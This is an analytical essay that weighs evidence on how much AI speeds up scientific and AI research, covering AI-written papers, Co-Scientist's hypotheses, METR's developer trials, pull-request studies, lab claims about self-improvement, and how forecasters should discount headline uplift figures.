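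The team submitted the three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, which received 40 other submissions. The reviewers knew that some papers might be AI-generated, but not which. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short of acceptance. The organisers told the team that they would in all likelihood have accepted the successful paper, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, so it was not published, despite the announcement's title.

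The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Three ordinary submissions would therefore have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. Even if each AI paper had only a 20% chance, at least one would get in about half the time. One acceptance in three is compatible with an acceptance rate anywhere from 6% to 79% (Wilson's method), so this result doesn't show whether the chosen papers were better or worse than the average human submission.

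Yamada and colleagues acknowledge the selection. They write that they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives review, not how often it does. They compare themselves to a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. Lu and colleagues add that without the filtering, the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. These are good answers for the claim they made. Human authors also hold back their weaker work, so the 70% baseline is itself a rate for selected papers.

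The filtering matters more for estimating what the system saves. If each idea had five runs, people read 15 manuscripts to find three worth submitting. According to the contributions list in Lu and colleagues' article, several team members read and checked many AI-generated papers. A fair comparison would set the computing and hours of reading for each accepted paper against what a research group normally spends on one.

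Peer review was also a weak measure of quality here. The paper reported that a technique meant to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts did not work, which suited a workshop devoted to negative results. The team then examined the code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. Such a test can't properly measure performance on new combinations, so the technique might have helped without anyone noticing. The reviewers asked for clearer reasoning and broader experiments, but Yamada and colleagues do not list the overlap among the reviewers' concerns.

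Lu and colleagues offer other evidence that doesn't depend on one hand-picked paper. They built an automated reviewer and used it to grade papers that the AI Scientist wrote with different language models. The average score rose with the models' release dates and with the amount of computing used per paper. Averages are much better evidence of a trend than a single success, but the automated reviewer was lenient. Its overall agreement with conference decisions was about as good as that of human reviewers, yet it recommended accepting 52% of the papers from 2025 that the conference had rejected. In an earlier experiment with two human committees, the corresponding figure was 17%. A lenient reviewer can still detect improvement, but its scores don't show how close the papers are to being publishable.

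### Two days against ten years

Google's Co-Scientist suggests hypotheses and leaves the experiments to people. Its language-model agents generate and criticise ideas, which the system ranks in a tournament of paired comparisons. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that Co-Scientist took two days to reach the main finding of a study that had taken biologists years. PsyPost reported in a headline that it had solved a mystery "that took humans a decade".

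Pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs travel between bacteria in virus-like shells and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They occur in many bacterial species, and nobody had published an explanation of how they reach so many. José Penadés, Tiago Dias da Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London had found that cf-PICIs use tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different bacteria. Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first.

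According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), Google's AI co-scientist received Costa's research question, his introduction and his list of references. Gottweis and colleagues call this "only minimal background information". Levey, in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, reports that the system could also use web search, databases and private documents that people submitted by hand. Writing an introduction and a reference list involves deciding which facts matter and picking a few papers out of thousands. If the biologists wrote theirs after they knew the answer, they had already done part of the search.

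The team had good reason to test the system on a problem they had already solved, since nobody could quickly check a hypothesis about an unsolved one. They had kept the result unpublished while a patent was pending, so the system could not have looked it up. The protein competition CASP also uses unpublished results. The system ranked the matching hypothesis first, so the biologists did not have to search a long list to find it. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, add that some of the other hypotheses in the top five opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

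This is good evidence that Co-Scientist can produce a useful hypothesis. To learn how often it does, someone would have to repeat the test on many solved but unpublished problems and count the failures. A fair baseline would be other microbiologists given the same introduction and references and two days to think. Maria Liakata, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into something new. She called the Google study "more of a showcase paper" and said other scientists could not readily replicate it without Google.

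The comparison of two days with ten years also uses two different endpoints. Co-Scientist proposed an explanation, while the biologists proposed one and confirmed it in the laboratory. Without their experiments, nobody would have known that the system's first choice was correct. If finding the hypothesis took one of the ten years, getting it instantly would have made the project 1.11 times faster, by the bottleneck formula. Costa hopes AI will also spare researchers dead ends. If wrong ideas had used up five of the ten years, a reliable first guess would have doubled the project's speed, but only if the biologists had trusted it enough to test it before other ideas.

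### Drugs that work in a dish

Gottweis and colleagues also had scientists test some of Co-Scientist's new suggestions, which is stronger evidence than matching a known answer. In each case, experts chose which suggestions to test. Success meant that a drug inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish, or that drugs acting on the proposed target reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue.

| Suggestions | Tested | Succeeded |
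|---|---|---|
| Approved drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia | 5 | 3 |
| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia | 3 | 1 |
| Targets for treating liver scarring | 3 | 2 |

The team deserves credit for reporting the failures, but the table lacks a baseline. Many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish, and nobody tested a matching set that the experts had picked without the AI. The oncologists chose the first five drugs from a list of 30, so the result also depends on their judgement.

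The successes also look less impressive in detail. KIRA6, the only success among the three drugs without earlier evidence, inhibited one type of leukaemia cell at a dose 18 times lower than it needed for the non-leukaemia control cells. That was the best result among four leukaemia types, and two of the others needed a higher dose than the control cells did. Binimetinib, a skin-cancer drug that was among the strongest in the first group, had already shown limited benefit in a trial on patients whose leukaemia had resisted earlier treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which might work better but needs its own trial.

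Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist behind the liver tests, told PsyPost that the system's output had surprised him. He found that only seven of more than 180,000 earlier papers on liver scarring mentioned vorinostat, one of the successful drugs, so the idea of using it was neglected but not entirely new.

Gottweis and colleagues also compared Co-Scientist with three ordinary language models. Experts ranked the four systems' answers to 11 research questions from first to fourth, and Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. If the experts had no preference, the expected average would be 2.5, and with only 11 questions a gap of 0.14 could easily be chance. Co-Scientist had a clearer lead in its own tournament, which its own agents judged. The team says the expert evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

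Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, suggests laboratory experiments and analyses the data. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts working on the same raw data confirmed Robin's conclusions. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that the papers on Robin and Co-Scientist mostly test the simple hypothesis that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. Scientific American describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. OpenAI's team chose a green-glowing protein because it gives a fast, clear signal. That makes the result easy to trust, but most biological questions have no such signal.

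These experiments can show that an AI's claim is wrong, which a language model's approval can't. But they are not independent, because Costa, Penadés and Peltz co-authored the Co-Scientist paper and Ginkgo was OpenAI's partner. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) suggests a suitably modest claim for results like Co-Scientist's, that the system generated candidates which gained laboratory support under expert guidance. In a stronger test, outside laboratories would try the top suggestions from the AI and from an expert without knowing which were which.

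### Failures the systems never read

These systems get many of their ideas from published papers, which report too few failures. In one study of social-science experiments, strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than findings of no effect. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites this figure and argues that AI scientists will make this bias worse. A search for evidence on a hypothesis mostly finds papers that support it, a language model turns them into a confident story, and an automated reviewer rewards the story for being clear and new.

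Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Many early studies supported the theory, but a large replication found little sign of the effect. An AI that retrieved only the early papers could propose a treatment based on the theory without inventing any facts.

Chauhan measures distortion in the published literature as the share of hypotheses that papers present as successful, minus the share that hold up. For psychology, this gives 92% − 36%, or 56 percentage points. Chauhan then multiplies three factors (1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for reviewing) and concludes that an AI system could amplify the distortion by a factor of about 2.2.

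The argument is conceptual, as Chauhan says, and nobody has measured those three factors in a working system. Each is defined to be at least one, so the formula can't represent an AI that corrects the bias. A good model might well correct some of it, since the literature on failed replications is also available to it. But in one study that Chauhan cites, ChatGPT wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised serious concerns, and none of them mentioned the retractions or concerns. The study used a small, older model, so current ones may do better.

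The AI Scientist discards research ideas that resemble published work, so it may repeat failures that were never published. If ten groups have tried an idea without success and none has written it up, the idea will pass this check as new. A physicist who relied on such a system in 2019 might have ended up trying the same neural networks that McGreivy and others were quietly failing to get working.

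Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of access to negative results among Co-Scientist's limitations, and Chauhan proposes databases of null results that AI systems could search. AI systems could also help fill these databases. The AI Scientist already records its code, errors and scores for every attempt, while a person has to find time to write up a failed experiment.

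## What AI does to the output of researchers and programmers

Few research groups hand a whole project to a system like the AI Scientist. Far more scientists and programmers use AI as an assistant, so AI's effect on research depends largely on uplift. Uplift is how many times more productive people are with AI than without it. Measuring it requires knowing what the same people would have done without AI, and fewer people now work without it.

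### A 44% gain that nobody could check

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an unnamed American company with more than a thousand researchers that had supposedly given its materials scientists an AI tool that proposed new materials. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that teams using the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations than teams without it.

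The claimed design was excellent. The company had supposedly given its teams the tool in random order, so early access depended on chance rather than enthusiasm. The paper also followed results from the laboratory to finished products, which nobody had done for GNoME or A-Lab.

MIT promoted the paper, and Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI* reports that it had "floored" professors in the field. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service among those that cited it.

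In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in a paper about AI in science. MIT says in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that privacy law prevents it from publishing the findings of its internal review. It had told the author to withdraw the paper, and when he did not, it asked the website hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the author thanks in a footnote, said they had also raised concerns about the paper. They spoke publicly because it was influencing projections of AI's effect on science, even though no journal had published it.

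The 44% figure spread partly because many people wanted to know whether AI made a real research department more productive, and this was the only large experiment that seemed to show whether it did. The results also looked plausible because the gain shrank from 44% for materials to 17% for products, much as one would expect if AI sped up an early step and the later ones stayed slow. But results can match what experts expect even when the underlying data are unsound.

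Outsiders could not check the data because the company was anonymous and its records were private. Readers had to rely on the reputations of MIT and of the economists who praised the paper. Each new citation made the figure look better established, although all of them led back to the same unpublished manuscript.

A forecaster should drop the 44% figure altogether rather than shrink it, because nobody can confirm that anyone measured it. The withdrawal leaves the question of whether AI helps materials scientists as open as it was before November 2024, and doesn't suggest that AI fails to help them.

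### Slower, but feeling faster

Programmers are easier to study than materials scientists because they finish many small tasks and their software records each one. In 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a randomised trial called *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI.

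The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The 19% slowdown applies to early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their own code so well that an assistant had little to add, so it is very weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The developers' error in judging their own speed is more useful today, because surveys that ask people how much AI helps them are still common. The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as they would have without AI, but they were working about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5.

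### The developers who would not work without it

A second trial had problems because developers had come to prefer working with AI so strongly. METR (2026) recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from August 2025 and collected more than 800 tasks. The raw results leaned towards a speed-up.

| Developers | Time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
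| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

If the errors in the first two rows are independent, chance alone would produce a swing that large only about 2% of the time. Something probably changed, though the returning developers were only part of the original group and worked on different tasks. Pooling the two groups in the second trial gives a time saving of about 6%.

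METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. The randomisation was sound, but it ensured a fair comparison only among the tasks and people that entered the trial. Several kinds of selection kept out or distorted the cases where AI helped most.

The first kind concerns which tasks developers submit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each by hand and 5% less time with AI, while the other two take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 42 with AI, a saving of nearly half. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

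The same selection happens when developers decide whether to join METR's trial. More of them than before refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. A developer who gets twice as much done with AI gives up more by taking part than one who gets 5% more done, so the trial tends to lose the developers AI helps most.

Unfinished tasks can reverse a study's result. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. Suppose four tasks would take 3, 4, 5 and 8 hours without AI, an average of 5, and similar tasks average 4.5 hours with AI. If the developer abandons the 8-hour task, the average without AI drops to 4 hours, and a true 10% reduction in time looks like a 12.5% increase.

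Finally, measurements of task time became unreliable because developers often turn to another task while an AI agent runs. If they count the waiting time as time spent on the first task, AI will seem to have saved less time than it did.

The speed-up hidden by selection is not necessarily enormous. METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks dropped out, which limits the bias. The missing tasks may also be worth less than the hours they would take by hand. A developer who would never have spent 20 hours on a task by hand has not saved 18 hours when AI finishes it in two. Some developers told METR that they now chose different work, of the sort AI does well.

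*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, estimates a time saving of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. Its 20% estimate deliberately favours tasks and people with high speed-ups to see how much selection might matter, but it still can't include tasks that nobody submitted.

The same trial will become harder to run as AI improves, because the developers who benefit most will be the least willing to join a comparison group. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and assigning fixed tasks so that participants can't withhold any.

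### One company's order to double output

Another approach is to study the records people leave when they use AI as they like. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version.

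The average developer at one company opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Estimates of how much of that increase came from AI depend on the comparison used.

| Comparison | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 times as many |
| Each developer against their own past | 1.72 times |
| The same, after removing changes shared by all developers in a given month | 1.46 times |
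| Only against colleagues who had not yet started using AI | 1.14 to 1.18 times |

He and colleagues avoided a simple comparison of users with non-users because the early adopters were already far more productive before they adopted AI. Their main estimate, 1.46, excludes anything that raised everyone's output in the same month, such as a busy season or pressure from managers. But if better models helped everyone at once in early 2026, it also excludes part of AI's effect. The two estimates in the last row have the same weakness, and they average over all the months since each developer started using AI, including early months when the gain was small. Neither is statistically significant at the usual level.

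When a measure becomes a target, people may try to raise it instead of doing the work it is meant to track. VibecodedThis reports in *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* that Amazon employees gamed an internal leaderboard that tracked their use of AI. Similarly, developers told to double their pull requests could split each one in two without doing more work.

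He and colleagues looked for this and found little sign of it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the extra pull requests included more new features and bug fixes, not just routine maintenance. Additional working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Length is weak evidence, since AI tends to write longer code than people do. The timing is stronger evidence, because output barely changed when the order went out and rose only after each developer began using AI. But He and colleagues could not tell how valuable the added code was.

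The increase in pull requests cost little in software fees. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, its main AI tool, or about $37 for each additional pull request. The larger burden fell on reviewers. Pull requests across the company had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to read.

The company coped mostly by having people review less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. So far the share of changes that developers later undid has not jumped, but this measure would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

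AI developers may face the same pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that publish AI projects on GitHub. Pull requests that showed signs of AI use were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific contributors seem to account for it.

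The data used by He and colleagues are private and the company they studied is anonymous, as in the withdrawn MIT study. Unlike that study, this one has six researchers who share responsibility for it. They have published the code for their analysis, and they argue that their most striking figure, 2.09, should be lowered to 1.46. But outsiders still can't check the records. He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was keen on AI, set no limit on spending and had many new projects. In code begun before 2022, the gain was only 12% and could have been due to chance.

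### Seventeen times the code

A pull request is an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to releases, the numbered versions of a program that developers make available to users. Between writing code and releasing it, developers save their work in commits, which are small bundles of changes with a short description.

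The study compared developers who began using an AI tool with similar developers who were active in the same week a year earlier. A comparison group from the same year would have been weaker because many developers who seemed not to use AI were using it privately. The table shows output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. The right-hand column adds agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

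| Output | With autocomplete only | With agents as well |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 times | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 |

A company that sells coding tools could cite one row to report that developers write 17 times as much code, and a sceptic could cite another to report that they release only 30% more software. Both would be quoting the same study correctly.

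People often take up a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make almost any tool seem to raise output. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose by a lasting 23% after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if all of that rise reflected busy projects, most of the effect of the AI tools would remain.

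The 180% rise in commits still exaggerates the growth in total output, because it is an average of individual percentages and the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. A hobbyist who goes from one commit a month to three counts for as much as a professional who goes from 60 to 180. With agents that work alongside the developer, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter, who had been making about 50 times as many commits. Weighting each quarter by its earlier output gives a rise of about 70%, compared with the reported average of 109%. Applying the same adjustment to all three kinds of tool lowers the total from 180% to roughly 100%. The most active developers are probably the better guide to the effect in AI laboratories.

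Demirer and colleagues attribute the falling numbers in the table to the steps people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a program is ready. They estimate that AI-written code and human effort are strong complements, so more code helps little without more human attention. They got this estimate by fitting a simplified model to the six autocomplete figures, and they don't claim to have identified how software production works.

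The 30% increase may understate what users gain, because it measures the number of releases and not what each one contains. A team that keeps its monthly schedule but puts twice as much into each version would show no increase. Releases also rose gradually after adoption, so they may have kept rising after week 30.

But the extra software has found few users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Total use of each month's new apps did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have time to find them. Limited public attention matters less for AI research, since a laboratory that builds a better tool for its own engineers doesn't need the public to find it.

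The two studies disagree about why the gains grow over time. Among the first people to adopt Claude Code, Demirer and colleagues found that the effect held steady for months and then jumped when Anthropic released a much better model, Opus 4.5. They conclude that better models drive most of the growth. In the other study, He and colleagues found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use. When they tested for jumps at model releases, a fake release date in a month without any launch produced an effect as large as the real ones. Growth from practice should level off once everyone has learned the tools, while growth from better models should continue for as long as the models improve.

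Science has a similar gap between output and progress. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *Could AI slow science?* that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while most measures of progress stayed flat or fell. They suggest that the growing number of papers may be a cause, because researchers can read only so many and fall back on work that is already famous. If so, AI would make things worse by adding more papers. They admit that every measure of progress is flawed. By one measure, based on citations, AlphaFold doesn't count as a breakthrough. But their argument is a good reason not to treat a rise in papers or pull requests as progress.

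### Inside the AI laboratories

AI companies use AI heavily in their own research. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop, some observers see this as a sign that fully automated AI research is coming, while others see AI as one more software tool. Most of the evidence on who is right comes from the companies themselves.

Staff opinion is the easiest evidence to collect. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and the publisher O'Reilly reports that they estimated a 50% boost in their productivity. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers said AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable, according to VibecodedThis.

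If Anthropic's engineers overestimated their gain as much as the developers in METR's first trial did, their self-reported 50% gain would really have been about zero. That correction is probably too harsh, since the trial covered only 16 people, who used older tools on code they knew unusually well. But it shows that the self-reported figure is weak evidence. People notice the typing time they save and may forget the time they spend checking and fixing the result. Anthropic's employees may also want to believe in AI coding tools because the company sells one.

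Measurements of single components are far more precise. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes many variants of a program, tests them and builds on the best. In 2025 the company announced that AlphaEvolve had made an important component of training its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training run by 1%. By the bottleneck formula, that component took only about 5% of the training time, so even reducing its time to zero would have shortened training by only about 5%.

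The 1% is a real saving on a very expensive computation, and ten such improvements would save almost 10%. But DeepMind chose which success to announce, and a shorter training run speeds up only one part of developing a model. Before that run, researchers have to come up with ideas and try them in smaller experiments.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It said that some components are becoming automated but people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

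A few weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links it to faster releases.

The two accounts may be compatible. AI can contribute a great deal to each new model without making models improve faster than before. If progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, the index might have slowed without AI's help. In that case, "no acceleration" is relative to last year, while "a major factor" is relative to a hypothetical year without AI. Launches can also become more frequent without faster progress, because a company can release smaller improvements more often.

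Incentives could also explain some of the difference, since signs of runaway improvement are alarming in a safety report but can be good publicity in an interview. The safety report deserves more weight because it refers to a measured index, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave a general description. Outsiders can't calculate from either source how much slower DeepMind would be without AI.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the test on Erdős conjectures, also examined how much of its own work AI could take over. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that Epoch gave six recent models tasks drawn from that work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

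In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and were poor at identifying which findings mattered. They also ranked their own output above better human work, so systems that use a language model to judge their own papers may overrate them.

The pass mark may understate how useful the models are. An employee given a draft that scores 82% might finish it in far less time than it would take to start from nothing, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The tasks also come from one small organisation, and much of the work at an AI laboratory is easier to check automatically than these tasks. Still, the 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores is a reason for caution when using benchmarks to estimate how much research AI can do.

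### Which evidence says most about the pace

All of these studies bear on how fast AI research is moving, some much more directly than others. The ranking below orders the kinds of evidence by how much they can show about the pace of AI progress, not by how careful the researchers were.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A laboratory's overall rate of progress (Google's index) | Whether the whole process has sped up |
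| 2 | Finished output of many developers (Demirer and colleagues) | How much of a coding gain survives the later steps |
| 3 | Randomised trials (METR) | Whether AI causes a saving on the tasks people submit |
| 4 | Tests on real work (Epoch AI) | Which parts of research still need people |
| 5 | Measured components (AlphaEvolve) | The exact gain on one part of the work |
| 6 | Intermediate output at one company (He and colleagues) | How much more code people can produce under good conditions |
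| 7 | Staff surveys (Anthropic) | How people feel about their tools |
| 8 | Executives' remarks (Kavukcuoglu) | What a company wants to emphasise |

The table excludes the withdrawn MIT study. Its loss matters because its claimed design would have placed it near the top.

A randomised trial would normally rank above an observational study such as Demirer and colleagues'. METR's first trial did, for the tools of its time. In the second, randomisation could no longer prevent selection bias, because developers had removed many of the most important cases before tasks were randomly assigned. If METR finds a way to keep those developers and tasks in its trials, the trials should rank above observational studies again. They would still measure only the time spent on programming tasks, which are one part of AI research.

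Tests on real work rank above component measurements because they can reveal what is slowing the process. A laboratory could make many improvements like AlphaEvolve's without learning that its models are poor at choosing which experiment to run. Staff surveys rank low as measures of speed, but they can suggest what to investigate. If engineers say they now spend their days reviewing code, someone can check that against the records, as He and colleagues did.

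Google's index comes first only because it measures the right thing. A rise in the index doesn't show how much AI contributed, because AI use, computing power and staff have all been growing at once. A company could narrow this down by publishing its index alongside its yearly spending on computing and its number of researchers. If the index began to rise faster than would be expected from those inputs, based on earlier years, AI would be a likely explanation.

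## How forecasters should discount a headline number

Forecasters of automated AI R&D have to turn evidence like Google's index, METR's trials and Anthropic's staff surveys into one estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Forecasting models project that estimate years ahead, so an error in it can move the predicted date by a year or more.

### Where the number goes in

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario AI 2027, bases its predictions on how much AI will speed up AI research. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, the group estimates how long people alone would need to get from one level of AI ability to the next, and how much AI would speed up that work along the way. It calls this speed-up the AI R&D progress multiplier. If people would need ten years and the multiplier averages five, the step takes two years.

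Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simpler model from the same group. It predicts when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model starts from the present gain, meaning the uplift minus one, and assumes that the gain keeps doubling at a steady pace until it is large enough. Kokotajlo's three inputs were:

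| Input | Estimate, August 2026 | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Present uplift in coding | 2 | METR's second trial (1.04 to 1.2), a survey of Anthropic's staff (4) and a private estimate for AI research work as a whole (1.7) |
| Time for the gain to double | 5 months | Anthropic's staff surveys (about 3.5 months after a correction) and the views of two other researchers |
| Uplift at which the company would fire its engineers | 20 | Judgement (the group's full model gives 32) |

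Of the sources in the table, only METR's trial measured how long people took, and METR thinks its result is too low. The rest rely on opinion or judgement.

With these inputs, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the model predicts May 2028. If Kokotajlo had started from the staff survey's figure of 4, it would have predicted about September 2027, and from the trial's figure of 1.2, about May 2029. Raising the final threshold from 20 to 32 matters much less, adding less than four months.

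Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a model that gives bottlenecks more weight. AI companies improve their systems by training them with more computing power and by finding better methods, which also takes computing power because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of researchers' speed. Researchers who work four times as fast find better methods twice as fast. If better methods account for half of all progress, overall progress is then only 1.5 times as fast.

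The square root and the bottleneck formula are both assumptions, and the bottleneck formula is the stricter one. The table compares how much faster researchers would find better methods under each assumption if their own work and experiments each used to take half the time.

| Researchers' own speed-up | Bottleneck formula | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
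| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

In the bottleneck formula, experiments take as long as before. In Cotra's model, faster researchers can get more out of the same computing power, perhaps by planning each experiment better, so the overall speed-up has no ceiling. The two are hard to distinguish at small speed-ups, but forecasts of explosive growth depend heavily on which is more accurate.

### Six steps from a claim to an estimate

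A forecaster can discount a headline number in six steps:

1. Restate the claim with its denominator, endpoint and baseline.
2. Correct the baseline.
3. Shrink the estimate towards what one expected beforehand.
4. Ask how well the endpoint predicts the outcome wanted.
5. Apply the bottleneck formula.
6. Ask whether the result transfers to AI research.

In Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026, the employees who replied thought, on average, that AI made them four times as fast at coding as they would have been without it. The figure of 4 is therefore an average of opinions, and it covers only those who replied.

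Working without AI is the right baseline for a forecaster who wants AI's total contribution. But a forecaster who extends a trend from late 2025 needs to correct that baseline, because the trend already includes the help AI was giving then. In Anthropic's surveys, the uplift was 1.25 seven months earlier, so the further speedup would be 4 divided by 1.25, or 3.2. The rest of this example uses the total contribution and keeps the 4.

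Shrinkage comes next. Speed-ups multiply, so it is best to work with their logarithms, which treat twice as fast and half as fast as equal distances from no change. The formula is:

estimate = w·x + (1 − w)·m, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

x is the logarithm of the reported number, and m is the logarithm of the value the forecaster expected before seeing the report (the prior centre). The prior spread, τ, is how widely true values tend to vary around that centre, and σ is the typical size of the error in the report. The weight w runs from 0, where the forecaster ignores the report, to 1, where the forecaster accepts it in full.

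Suppose the prior centre is 1.2, the top of the range from METR's second trial, and the two spreads are equal. Then w is 0.5, and the estimate is halfway between 4 and 1.2 on the logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 4 × 1.2, or about 2.2. Kokotajlo chose 2 by weighing similar evidence informally.

The hardest part is judging the error in the reported number. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and the difficulty people have in judging their own uplift. These are reasons to choose a large σ. The table shows how a larger σ changes the estimate, and what the bottleneck formula then gives if AI speeds up 40% or 90% of the work.

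| Error in the report | w | Shrunk estimate | Overall, 40% of the work | Overall, 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the prior spread | 0.8 | 3.1 | 1.38 | 2.59 |
| Equal to the prior spread | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.28 | 1.96 |
| Twice the prior spread | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.16 | 1.45 |

In the middle row, a reported factor of 4 becomes an overall speed-up of 1.28 or 1.96. The choice of σ hardly matters if AI covers only 40% of the work but matters a good deal if it covers 90%, so a forecaster who expects AI to take over most research has more reason to want better measurements.

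These are central estimates with wide margins. If both spreads are 0.5 in logarithms, the 95% range around 2.2 runs from 1.1 to 4.4.

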